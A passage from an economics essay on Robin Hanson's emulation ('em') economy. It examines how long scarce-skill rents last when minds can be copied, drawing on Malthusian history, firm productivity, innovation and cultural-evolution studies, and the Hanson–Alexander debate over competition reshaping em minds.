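Preferences that add nothing to output still cost a clan money when tasks keep changing, but new tasks might let the clan earn enough to cover that cost. Suppose a government rewrites its tax code, and for a while only one clan of advisers knows the new rules. The clan can charge more than it costs to run its copies, and its members can spend the difference on evenings with friends. That difference is a rent, meaning pay above running cost that lasts while a skill is scarce. If new work kept creating rents, some clans could always afford such preferences. How many could do so depends on how long skills stay scarce and on who collects the rent.

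### A model of scarce skills

Suppose disruptions hit each task at random, at an average rate of λ a year. After each one, the first workers to master the new version of the task earn a premium for τ years, until rivals have trained. A task pays a premium now if at least one disruption has hit it in the past τ years. The chance that none has is e^(−λτ), so the share of tasks that pay a premium is

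1 − e^(−λτ)

If a disruption comes every ten years on average and training takes five years, λτ is 0.5 and the share is 39%. If training takes one year, the share is 10%. Disruptions exactly ten years apart would give 50% in the five-year case. Random disruptions give a smaller share because a new premium sometimes starts before the last one has ended.

The share of tasks that pay a premium depends only on λτ, the rate of disruptions times the training time, so faster change doesn't raise that share if training speeds up by the same factor. If training time falls from five years to one, disruptions have to come every two years instead of every ten to keep the share at 39%.

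A clan with expensive tastes also has to pay for them in years without a premium. In the five-year case, runs of premium years average about six and a half years, and the gaps between them average ten. About one gap in seven lasts more than twenty years. Suppose evenings with friends add 10% to a clan's running costs every year, and the clan saves in good years to pay for them in bad ones. The last column shows the premium it needs in the good years.

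| Time rivals need to train | Share of tasks paying a premium | Premium needed, relative to running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 39% | 25% |
| 1 year | 10% | 105% |
| 1 month | 0.8% | 1,200% |

These figures are generous to the sociable clan, because they assume that it wins the premium every time a disruption hits its trade.

### Why copying shortens the wait

Among people, a wage premium for a scarce skill lasts until enough newcomers have trained to fill the jobs, and each of them has to learn the skill separately. Adão and colleagues found that American employers after 1980 had to wait for a new generation of workers. Among ems, the premium can end as soon as a second clan has trained one emulation to copy, because that clan can then supply as many workers as there are machines to run them.

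The trainee can also run faster than the workers it will compete with. At a million times human speed, five subjective years of study take less than three minutes. A worker at 1,000 times human speed experiences less than two days in that time, so τ is about 0.005 years on the worker's clock. With a disruption every ten years, only 0.05% of tasks pay a premium.

That figure applies to skills that an em can learn from books and simulations. If mastering a skill takes two calendar days of handling real equipment or dealing with human clients, a worker running at 1,000 times human speed has five and a half subjective years before a rival appears, and the share of tasks paying a premium rises back to 42%. Rents should therefore last longest in work that has to keep pace with the physical world, where selection on templates is also slowest.

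Quick copying can discourage rivals from training. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a second tax adviser. Once two clans offer equally good advisers and compete on price, pay falls to running cost, and the second clan never recovers the $1 million. If it foresees this, it stays out, and the first clan keeps its premium until the tax code changes. Clients can end the premium by paying for the second clan's training themselves, which is worthwhile if the premium would otherwise cost them more than $1 million in total.

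The cost of training one rival puts a rough ceiling on the total rent in an occupation, and in a large occupation that ceiling is very low per copy. A million separate clients might struggle to agree on who should pay for the training, so rents in common occupations could stay above the ceiling for a while. But a single large employer would not have that problem, nor would an investor who signed up clients before paying for the training.

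### Who collects the premium

Suppose the tax clan runs 1,000 copies, each on a machine that costs $1 an hour, and clients pay $1.50 an hour for each copy. The clan then brings in $500 an hour more than it costs to run. If each copy bargains for itself and anyone can start more copies, competition pushes the price down to $1 and clients keep the $500. If the clan controls its templates and sets one price, it keeps the $500 and can spend it on evenings with friends. If an investor owns the exclusive right to copy the template, the investor gets the $500 and the copies earn only their running costs.

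Hanson expects clans to be in control. In his chapter summaries, they negotiate over labour as a unit, and ems trust their clans more than people trust their families. He argues in a comment on Overcoming Bias that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a contractual share of their wages, which stops a copy from agreeing to work for bare subsistence. He says a clan without such contracts can't cover its costs and goes bankrupt.

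A reader there doubts that anyone could enforce these contracts. A copy that has to choose between a low wage and not running will take the low wage, and it has nothing to lose by breaking its promise. Employers can then copy that defector, so one is enough to destroy the clan's margin. The reader concludes that wages will equal hardware cost.

Hanson's answer is convincing about training costs, since clans that never recover them will stop training. It is less convincing about earnings above those costs, because a clan that recovers only its training costs also survives. The reader's objection depends on whether a defector can find a machine and a client without its clan's permission. Machine owners could require that permission, but a defector might need only one careless or dishonest owner. Hanson says most ems will fear mind theft, partly because they would lose their investments, and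 will have many ways to guard against it. A stolen template would end a premium at once, however long the skill takes to learn.

Ownership by outsiders might be less common than one would expect. Hanson thinks em slavery is possible but that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. By the same reasoning, investors would gain little from copying rights in ordinary trades, but a good deal in the few where a skill stays scarce.

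Some premiums would not depend on technological change. Even under the harshest competition, the clan that is best in the world at a job can charge for the difference between its productivity and the runner-up's. But in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson argues that ems will earn almost nothing extra for being smart, healthy or good-looking, because the most able ems can be as plentiful as any others. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

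Hanson estimates how much more productive the best worker is than the second best in *Boost For Being Best*, a post on Overcoming Bias. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10 billion people is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best is 0.147 standard deviations behind. Using the spread of present wages, he calculates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. The best clan could therefore take about 20 minutes more leisure a day than would maximize its output. If the gaps were like those among the five richest people, about 10% each, it could take an extra hour. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second best 10.

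Hanson replies to a reader that almost all ems would be the very best at what they do, so these minutes would be typical of em life. Those minutes would not be enough for Mira, the bookkeeper whose sociable copies close about 5% fewer ledgers than her unsociable ones. A rival clan only 3% behind the unsociable copies would be ahead of the sociable ones.

Even a clan that collects a premium may not spend it on leisure. Another reader suggests that when an important new technology arrives, the most efficient clan might train one member in it, switch off all the others and copy that member. Members who shared control equally would probably refuse. Hanson replies that because clan members are so alike, a clan is the best candidate for an organisation that its members really control. He adds that his figures show how much a clan could spend on leisure, but that it could spend the money on other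 things instead.

How a clan spends its premium can also affect whether it earns the next one. Suppose two equally able clans compete for each new task by trying out trainees, and the clan with the best trainee wins. One clan spends its whole premium on trainees, while the other spends half on trainees and half on evenings with friends. They start with equal premiums, so the first can afford twice as many trainees and expects to win two new tasks in three. That gives it twice the premium income, which it again spends on trainees, so it expects to win four in five, and then eight in nine. The sociable clan's share of the premiums falls from a half to a third, a fifth and a ninth, although both clans earn premiums throughout. The sociable clan can avoid this decline only if it is so much better suited to some of the new tasks that its rival's extra trainees make no difference.

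### How quickly incomes fell before industry

Economic history offers some evidence on how long earnings stay above subsistence when population can respond. The economists Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested Malthus's claim that better technology made preindustrial societies larger without making them richer. In their model the amount of land is fixed, each child costs ρ to raise, and parents spend a share γ of their income on children. If α is the share of output that depends on land, the next generation's income is

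y′ = (ρ/γ)^α · y^(1−α)

Income stops changing when it reaches ρ/γ. This value does not depend on the level of technology, because better tools raise income only until population catches up. If α is 1/3, a plague that kills half the population raises income by 26%. The gain falls to 17% in the next generation, 11% in the one after, and then 7%.

To test this, Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a source of technological advantage that didn't come from population, because dense populations may produce better technology. They used the date each region took up farming, which depended partly on how many domesticable wild plants and animals lived there. Regions with an earlier start or better land had denser populations in all three years, but the estimated effects on income per head were about a tenth as large as those on density and not significantly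 different from zero. Income data from these periods are scarce, so a small effect on income is still possible.

This is good evidence of where incomes ended up, but weaker evidence of how long they took to get there, since the comparisons are centuries apart. Sudden falls in population are more useful for measuring the timing. The Black Death killed a third or more of England's people in 1348 and 1349. In Gregory Clark's (2005) series of English wages, builders' real pay roughly doubled over the following century and was back near its old level only by about 1600. Plague kept returning for generations and held the population down, so the slow fall in wages reflects new deaths as well as slow births.

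Spain provides a case with a single shock. From 1609 the crown expelled the Moriscos, descendants of Muslims who had converted to Christianity. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, found that population and total output fell sharply in the districts the Moriscos had left, but output per head rose, as Malthus would have predicted. The expected return to normal was slow, with the delay lasting up to 1786, 177 years after the expulsion began. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that the delay may have been partly due to cultural differences and to extractive institutions, under which a few powerful people take much of what others produce.

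Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche (2020), in *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne*, used parish registers to compare five villages repopulated by new settlers with three neighbouring Christian villages that had had no Moriscos to expel. The settlers married younger, fewer of them stayed single, and population grew faster. But more people left the repopulated villages, and wills show that villagers there were worse off. Output per head could be higher across a district while its settlers were poor if landlords kept the difference.

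Most of the delay in England would not apply to ems, since nobody has to raise them. If a disaster destroyed half of all ems but left their machines intact, the machines would be like England's empty farms, but owners could refill them the same day with ems already in storage. Any rise in wages would end before most ems noticed it.

The Spanish delay is more relevant, because copying doesn't remove institutions. Someone who owns the only template for a job can limit its copies, just as landlords could set terms that kept settlers away. Output per copy might then stay high for a long time, but the template's owner would collect the surplus, and the copies might live no better than the settlers in those five villages.

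Ashraf and Galor's formula also allows a population to stay above subsistence permanently if every clan spends only part of its earnings on copies. For emulations, ρ is the running cost of a copy and γ is the share of earnings that clans spend on making copies. If every clan spends 90%, income settles 11% above running cost. If one clan then raises its share to 95% and grows large enough to set the wage, income falls to 5% above running cost, and the clans that still spend 90% shrink by about 5% a round.

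### What firms and innovators keep

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that rivals don't copy good methods quickly. The economist Chad Syverson (2011) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. He also reports that plants keep roughly 60% to 80% of their lead or shortfall from one year to the next. At 80%, a lead takes about three years to halve.

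Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied makers of simple products such as ice, plywood and ready-mixed concrete, for which they had separate measures of each plant's output and price. Some plants could sell more than others at the same price because of their location or customer relationships. These differences in demand lasted longer than differences in physical efficiency and had more effect on which plants survived.

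Copying would probably close the efficiency gaps faster than the demand gaps. If a plant does well because of its staff, a rival could hire copies of them, though it would need a clan willing to sell to both firms. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, which would preserve much of what the members know about working together. Copying workers doesn't reproduce a good location or loyal customers, so those advantages could last among ems much as they do now. But they belong to firms, and a firm has no reason to share the proceeds with a worker it can replace with a copy, so a bookkeeper might earn the same at a well-placed firm as at a badly placed one.

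Evidence on innovators points to smaller rents still. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), whose work NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises, estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation after the Second World War. Buyers got nearly all the rest, through lower prices and better products. The estimate combines two figures. Innovators keep about 7% of the gains at first, and their profits then shrink by about 20% a year as others catch up. If the gains themselves last indefinitely and r is the yearly rate at which investors discount the future, the innovator's share of the total value is

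7% × r / (r + 20%)

A discount rate of 9% gives 2.2%.

The same formula gives a lower share for ems even if rivals catch up no faster in subjective time. Hanson's em economy grows 0.8% per subjective year. If investors discount at one to two times that rate, innovators capture only 0.3% to 0.5% of the gains, because at such low rates the gains that arrive long after the profits have ended still count for a lot. Quicker imitation would lower the share further. Where the gains reach buyers as cheaper computing, running a copy costs less, and clans that want to grow will use the saving to run more copies. Ashraf and Galor found the same outcome for land and farming technology.

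Investors can badly misjudge how much of the gains an innovator will keep. Nordhaus considered a hypothetical sudden acceleration in "new economy" productivity after 1995 that initially added about $75 billion a year in gains. He calculated that if entrepreneurs could keep 90% of those gains, their firms should have become about $6 trillion more valuable, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. He estimated that innovators keep about a fortieth of that share. A clan that borrowed against its premiums with similar optimism could still have debts to repay after rivals had trained, leaving it less to spend on friends than a clan that had never earned a premium.

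AI models are the only copyable mental workers now on sale, and their prices show that leads are short but that whoever controls copying earns lasting rents. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with start-ups and programmers, found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. The ten models that handled about 60% of use in December 2025 had all come out since February. Yet developers of closed models rarely cut their prices after launch. Open models, which any firm with enough computing power can run, cost about 90% less at the same measured ability but made up only about 25% of use in December. Competition was no slower a year later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon,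 released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. It cost $6.86 per coding task, against $12.61 and $15.47 for two Anthropic models with similar scores. Unlike ems, these models have no clan to bargain for them and no earnings of their own, so any premium goes to the developer. Developers can also redesign a model between releases, which Hanson assumes nobody could do with ems, so the best em in a trade might keep its lead longer than the best model does.

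## Which values gain when the environment keeps moving

A rent can protect a value that lowers profits only until rivals catch up, but a value would need no protection if change itself made it profitable. A love of learning might meet this condition by helping whichever way the work moves. Its benefit would then belong to the steady component of selection, which would favour it for as long as the work kept changing. Change adds only a fluctuating component to selection for sociability, because new work may reward it one year and penalise it the next.

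A value therefore gains from disequilibrium if it raises output when tasks change and has no cheaper substitute. Many traits that help people cope with change meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet in an em economy, because a firm can often copy a worker who has already adapted.

### Curiosity when one template can learn for everyone

Suppose a curious bookkeeper spends 2% of her time reading things her job doesn't require. When the job changes, she masters the new version in one year, while an incurious colleague takes three, and both work at half speed until they have learned it. She loses half a year of output with each change, and he loses a year and a half. She therefore produces more than he does overall if the job changes more often than once in 50 years. With a change every ten years, she is about 8% ahead. If the job changes only once a century, she is 1%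 behind.

This assumes that every worker has to learn the new version separately. An em firm can retrain one template and replace all the other copies, so curiosity saves one year of output for the whole trade instead of one year per worker. In a trade with fifty copies, the job would have to change every year for curiosity to be worth 2% of everybody's time. With a million copies, it would have to change every 26 minutes. A firm can also run the slower learner faster, and at a million times human speed, his two extra years take about a minute.

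Copying is a poor substitute for learning when each copy has something different to learn. A bookkeeper may spend a year working out how one family runs its six companies, but that knowledge is little use to a colleague with another client. Copying also can't supply a method that nobody has found yet. If a curious trainee notices a shortcut that makes every copy 3% faster, the total gain grows with the size of the trade, so even the largest trades have reason to employ some curious trainees. Firms could teach the shortcut to an incurious template, but if it is a knack that can't be taught, they have to copy the person who has it. They then get her curiosity too, unless they can suppress it without spoiling the knack.

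### What schooling is worth when methods change

Economists have studied the benefits of learning under change mainly in farming. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argue that educated farmers adopt new methods earlier because they are better at telling promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who gets little from the technical journals is wise to wait until a neighbour has tried the new method successfully. They accept that some of the pattern may arise because prosperous, forward-looking families can also afford more schooling.

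In their second model, the best available technology improves at a rate λ, and managers close a fraction φ of the gap between it and the technology in use each year. Better-educated managers have a higher φ. In the long run the gap, measured relative to the technology in use, settles at

λ/φ

which has the same form as the lag k/s in the selection models. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year. Raising φ from 10% to 20% halves the gap from 20% to 10% and makes the technology in use about 9% better. If technology improves by only 0.4% a year, which is roughly the innovation that Hanson's figures imply per subjective year, the same increase in φ is worth about 2%. If technology stands still, it is worth nothing in the long run.

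The evidence from farming is mostly consistent with the model. In *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974), the economist Theodore Schultz theorised that education is valuable because it helps people respond when modernisation throws an economy out of balance. Foster and Rosenzweig tested this in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, using data from India's green revolution, when new crop varieties spread quickly. Returns to primary schooling rose during this period, particularly where farming was growing fastest. In a review of the field, *Human Capital* (1999), Huffman finds considerable evidence that schooling becomes a valuable skill when farming starts to modernise, but calls it a puzzle that schooling doesn't have broader direct effects on agriculture.

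This is good evidence that change rewards the ability to judge new methods, but weak evidence that it would reward a love of learning among ems, because a firm can copy an em that is already educated. Educated farmers stayed scarce in India because each child had to go through primary school. Once one em has the relevant education, every farm that can afford a machine to run a copy can have an educated manager, and farms no longer differ in how well they judge new seed.

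### Experience, ability and younger copies

Change also lowers the value of what workers already know. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, studied this using about 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. Among advertisements by the same employer for the same job in the same city, 29% asked in 2019 for at least one skill that had been rare or absent in 2007. The figure was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs.

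Deming and Noray then compared the earnings of graduates aged 23 to 50. The pay advantage of subjects that led to fast-changing jobs was largest early in a career. A subject one standard deviation higher on their measure, about the difference between engineering and history, paid 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at 50. When they excluded education graduates, many of whom become teachers on fixed pay scales, the premium fell from 52% to 16%. They accept that other differences between careers, such as the number of promotion levels, must explain part of the pattern, but they found a similar one in data from the 1980s, when computers were transforming technical jobs.

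Their model explains the decline as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker who starts with skill H, learns an amount a each year and loses a fraction Δ of the value of all that skill each year earns, after t years,

w(H + at)(1 − Δ)^t

where w is the rate of pay per unit of skill. Take a starting wage of $10 and learning worth $1 a year. After ten years the worker earns $16.30 if 2% of skill becomes obsolete each year, but only $12 if 5% does.

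Deming and Noray found that fast learners tend to leave fast-changing careers. Graduates who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely by 40. The model implies that able people leave because what they learn stays useful longer in other careers. In the example, learning twice as fast adds $8.20 to the wage after ten years in the slow-changing career and $6 in the fast-changing one.

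Selection depends on the ratio of earnings, however, and a fast learner earns 50% more than an ordinary one in both careers. Faster obsolescence therefore neither helps nor hurts general ability in this model. Ability would gain from change if it also helped workers adopt new methods sooner. Nelson and Phelps assume that it does, but Deming and Noray's model leaves this out. Among ems, even this gain would go mainly to trainees, because a clan can store a specialist for every task it already knows and needs a generalist only for tasks that nobody has done before.

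The results strengthen the objection that firms can get flexibility by using younger copies, so change need not favour flexible values. Hanson expects em minds to become less flexible with age. When the work changes, a firm can go back to a save made at 25 and retrain it, giving up whatever the older version had learned since. That is a large loss in a stable trade. Faster change increases the firm's need for flexible workers, and it also makes more of the older version's knowledge out of date, so the firm loses less by going back to the save.

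This objection is convincing for skills and for ordinary open-mindedness, which a 25-year-old has whether or not she will still have it at 70. It is less convincing for judgement that takes decades to form and still applies to new work, such as knowing when a client is lying. A firm that needs both open-mindedness and this kind of judgement would gain from an em who stays open-minded into old age, because a younger copy would lack the judgement.

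### Copying colleagues and keeping a few dissenters

Researchers in cultural evolution have studied when it is better to learn for oneself and when to copy others. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published the best-known model in 1988. In it, some people work out the right behaviour for themselves, which takes effort, and others copy somebody from the previous generation, whose behaviour may be out of date. Suppose that being right is worth 1, that the effort of working it out subtracts 0.3, and that each change in the environment makes all earlier answers wrong. If the environment changes in 10% of generations, the population settles at about 74% copiers. The share of copiers falls to about 42% if it changes in 20% of generations, and to zero if it changes in 30%.

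Copying spreads in Rogers's model but makes nobody better off in the end, since the average payoff is 0.7 in all three cases. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1995 that copying raises the average if it lets people learn more selectively, working things out for themselves when that is easy and imitating others when it is hard.

The copiers in Rogers's model are at a disadvantage because their information is a generation old. An em that starts work moments after its template finishes training has almost no such delay, so frequent change would only require the clan to retrain the template often, without every copy having to find things out for itself.

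Change might still favour some variety within a clan. In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) put 4,800 people into 180 simulated populations of 40, each lasting 40 generations. Participants judged whether a display held more blue or yellow dots. Some saw the dots for a second, which was enough to be right more than 95% of the time. Others saw only earlier participants' choices, though in some versions they could accept a penalty to see the dots too. Copying carried a smaller penalty than looking, so a copier left more offspring on average if the copied answer was right more than about 55% of the time. The right answer switched every ten generations, and a copier who followed the old majority then left less than a tenth as many offspring as someone who had looked.

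Participants adapted to this in some ways, using the degree of agreement among earlier participants to decide when to look for themselves or go against the majority. Some consistently chose the minority answer, which kept it in circulation and helped the population when it became the right one. But most participants conformed strongly, which made the losses after each switch worse. Morgan and colleagues conclude that human social learning is a compromise between responding to change and passing on useful knowledge accurately.

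A clan that runs a million copies of one template conforms more than any of these populations, but it could keep a few dissenters with little loss of output. If other templates do the work 5% worse, running them on 1% of the machines lowers output by 0.05%. Suppose each change in the work lowers the main template's output by 10% until somebody notices, and the dissenters reveal the change one round sooner. Keeping them then raises average output if the work changes more than once in 200 rounds.

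So variety passes the test more easily than curiosity does, but the experiment probably overstates the value of variety. There were only two possible answers, so the contrary minority was bound to be right after the next switch, whereas new software may need a temperament that no template in the clan has. A clan can also keep variety without anyone valuing it, as long as the firm keeps paying for the dissenters' machines.

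Rapid change seems to select against attachment to tradition when an em is attached to a particular method. A bookkeeper who loves one ledger program will resist the next, or do worse with it, so each change puts her at a disadvantage. But a love of getting the accounts exactly right carries over to any program, so change doesn't select against it as long as clients still pay for accuracy.

### Does innovation favour risk-takers?

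Risk-taking seems likely to gain, since new technologies need people willing to try them. Galor and Michalopoulos (2011), in *Evolution and the Growth Process*, model an economy in which risk-tolerant people speed up innovation and pass the trait to their children. In their model, the trait spreads early in development and declines later. They cite studies finding that risk-tolerant people have more children than others in poor countries and fewer in rich ones.

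In the model, this reversal happens because risk-tolerant people respond more strongly to prices, not because change is fast. When incomes are low, a parent's time is cheap, so children cost little compared with other things, and the risk-tolerant spend more on them. As incomes rise, a parent's time becomes expensive, and the same people switch to consumption. Neither effect carries over easily to ems, since a copy takes up machine time instead of a parent's time. The model gives a reason to think that risk-takers cause innovation, but not that innovation favours them.

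Biological models of risk apply to ems because they distinguish risks that people face separately from risks they share. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) explain why selection should make people more averse to shared risks, such as a drought that strikes everybody at once, than to separate ones. Separate gambles even out across a family, just as a bold clan's losses even out when it works in two trades with opposite cycles. Robson and Robalino report experiments in which people made this distinction even when they shared the risk only with others in the laboratory.

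Copies of one template tend to make the same choice for the same reasons, so their risks are unusually correlated. Suppose each new tool has an independent 5% chance of being a great improvement. A clan whose 100 trial copies all test the same tool has a 5% chance of finding one. If they each test a different tool, the chance is over 99%. The clan doesn't need bold copies for this, because a cautious em would agree to test an odd new tool if the clan covered its running costs when the tool failed. Clans that can insure their members this way have less need for courage, so change would favour good insurance more than a taste for danger.

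### Curiosity as a tool

Robson and Robalino explain why selection often builds in a liking for useful things, which suggests that ems could come to like learning for its own sake, though selection might instead favour ems that learn only as much as their work rewards. In their example, option A leaves two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. Someone who tries each option once and then commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie, will choose B a third of the time and leave 1.56 offspring on average. Someone born with a liking for A always chooses it and leaves 1.67. The inborn liking does better because it reflects the experience of many ancestors, while one person sees too few results to tell which option is better.

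Selection could also favour curiosity because it is useful, even though a curious em values learning for its own sake. The benefits of learning often come late or not at all, so an em that enjoys reading would carry on when one that reads only for a visible benefit would often stop too soon.

But unlike a single person, a firm with 10,000 copies of an em can let half of them read for an hour a day, compare the two groups' output a few years later, and tell every copy how much to read. An em that follows this instruction without enjoying it gains as much as one that would have read anyway. A built-in liking for reading keeps its advantage only where nobody can measure the payoff. If reading produces one valuable idea per 10,000 years of work, a million copies would produce about a hundred a year, which is enough to measure. Fifty copies would produce one every 200 years, so their employer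 couldn't measure the benefit.

In the small trade, curiosity could be worth having for its own sake, but there would be little evidence to select on. Ems there would probably be curious because the original human was, not because selection had favored curiosity.

### The traits Hanson expects

Hanson's forecast gives little weight to adaptability. He expects his able, workaholic ems to rely more on accumulated knowledge ("crystallised" intelligence) than on quick solutions to new problems ("fluid" intelligence), and to do their best work at an age between 50 and a few centuries. He also expects them to move back towards the values of subsistence farmers, such as conformity, religion, marriage and hard work, because he thinks wealth allowed people to abandon them. His reasons differ from trait to trait, so faster change would affect some forecasts more than others.

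| Trait | Hanson's main reason | Likely effect of faster-changing work |
|---|---|---|
| Workaholism | Low pay and strict selection of whom to copy | Little |
| Accumulated skill and late peak | Long careers in jobs that hardly change | Weaker, as firms return to younger copies |
| Farmer-like values | Poverty | Conformity costs more, self-discipline does not |
| Ease with ending short-lived copies | Cheaper work | Little, though more learning is lost |

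Hanson's forecast of old, experienced workers depends on his claim that ems would need little retraining in a century. If that claim is wrong, his typical em would be younger and more adaptable but would work just as hard.

### What competition might remove

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that competition would remove far more than Hanson allows. His review of *The Age of Em* places Hanson's future on a path to an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In this economy, companies run by algorithms make goods for other companies run by algorithms, and nobody benefits. Along the path, ems first lose their leisure and then have their minds altered.

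Alexander expects the alterations to come quickly. Hanson thinks ems might suppress their sexuality with small, drug-like adjustments to the emulation, and Alexander replies that existing medicines can already do this. Firms could give every worker the equivalent of a powerful stimulant, limited to the parts of the brain where it helps. They could test it on thousands of copies and reload any mind it damaged. An em distracted from its contracts by philosophy would get a higher dose. Worse, an employer might control the part of the emulation that produces pleasure, and so create workers who only ever want to think about the task.

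In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that human habits mostly exist because they once helped people compete, so firms would do better to adapt them than to discard them. Breaks improve output even in workers who are already motivated. Workers whose minds wander find problems and opportunities that nobody assigned them to look for. Those who build good relationships often do better than those who attend only to the task, and love and sex can help people form and keep such relationships. Hanson points out that Alexander writes long, careful essays despite having a demanding job, and doubts that drugs to keep him on task would make him more productive overall. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances.

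Hanson's argument is strongest when the work keeps changing, because a firm that doesn't know what next year's problems will be can't be sure which mental habits are useless, and removing one is risky. In a job that stays the same for a century, a firm can remove one habit at a time from thousands of copies and keep the changes that raise output. But Hanson also predicts that typical em jobs will be very stable, and the more stable they are, the stronger Alexander's case becomes. The incentive to make such changes would be strong. As a reader commented under Hanson's post, an altered em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an entire industry.

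Change favors leisure less than it favors mind-wandering. According to research that Hanson cites in his book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so people should spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks. People need these breaks whether or not the environment is changing, and ems have a substitute for them. Shulman suggests saving an em at its most alert and loading a fresh copy for each short task, which he thinks might multiply output severalfold. For longer tasks, firms could save the em again after it had learned the background. New kinds of work would need more of this preparation, during which the em would still get tired, so change might preserve some rest. Longer leisure would have to depend on rents, on owning a machine, or on every copy sharing the memory of a single holiday.

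Play is harder to judge, because it might be practice for situations that nobody has foreseen. Firms can replace practice for a known task with simulated training, which is more efficient because they choose what the em practises, but they can't simulate a problem they haven't imagined. By Hanson's account, foragers played more than farmers, and people have regained leisure since industry began to change work quickly. But people also became rich, which could explain the added leisure, so this history is weak evidence that rapid change favours play. Nobody yet knows whether play would make an em better at new tasks, or by how much.

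### The price of keeping values fixed

Some clans may want to keep their values whether or not the environment rewards them. To do this, Shulman proposes that members of a group of copies agree in advance to end after a short period of work, with fresh copies from the same saved state replacing them before experience can change their loyalties. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way. Two countries that distrusted each other could exchange inspectors who regularly returned to their saved state, so neither country would need to fear that the inspectors would carry its secrets home.

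In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that relying on brief copies of a single version could greatly reduce innovation. Ems adapt differently to different tasks, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The version that is best on average may therefore be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that values sit in a small, separate part of the mind that a clan could hold fixed while the rest changed. He thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the cooperation Shulman wants at a lower cost. He accepts, however, that copies of one highly trained em doing similar work would find it easier to share values.

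Faster change makes resetting more expensive, because a saved state goes out of date sooner. Suppose copies from an old file lose 0.5% of their output for each year of its age, compared with rivals who keep up. Whenever the clan updates the file, it checks that the new version still has the right values, which costs 1% of a year's output. If it updates every T years, the average yearly cost is

0.5% × T/2 + 1%/T

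The clan loses the least output, 1%, if it updates every two years. If the work changes four times as fast, the best interval is one year and the loss doubles to 2%. The loss rises with the square root of the speed of change. The clan also has to approve twice as many new versions, and each is another chance for a changed value to pass the check. If the clan never updates, its copies are 39% behind after a century at the slower speed and 87% behind at the faster one.

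The clan could also return to the original scan and retrain it from the start each time the work changes. Training may still alter the trainee's values, but these changes would not build up from one update to the next. Shulman notes that some training improvements would work on unrelated ems, so better teaching methods could survive a reset even though the minds that first benefited from them did not.

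Whether this is practical for a clan depends on its size. If training takes twenty subjective years and the trade employs a million copies, each reset takes about ten minutes of work per copy, and resetting every year would use 0.002% of output. For fifty specialists in Maltese shipping law, the same training takes nearly five months of work per copy. Resets would use 4% of their output if the law changed every ten years, and 40% if it changed every year.
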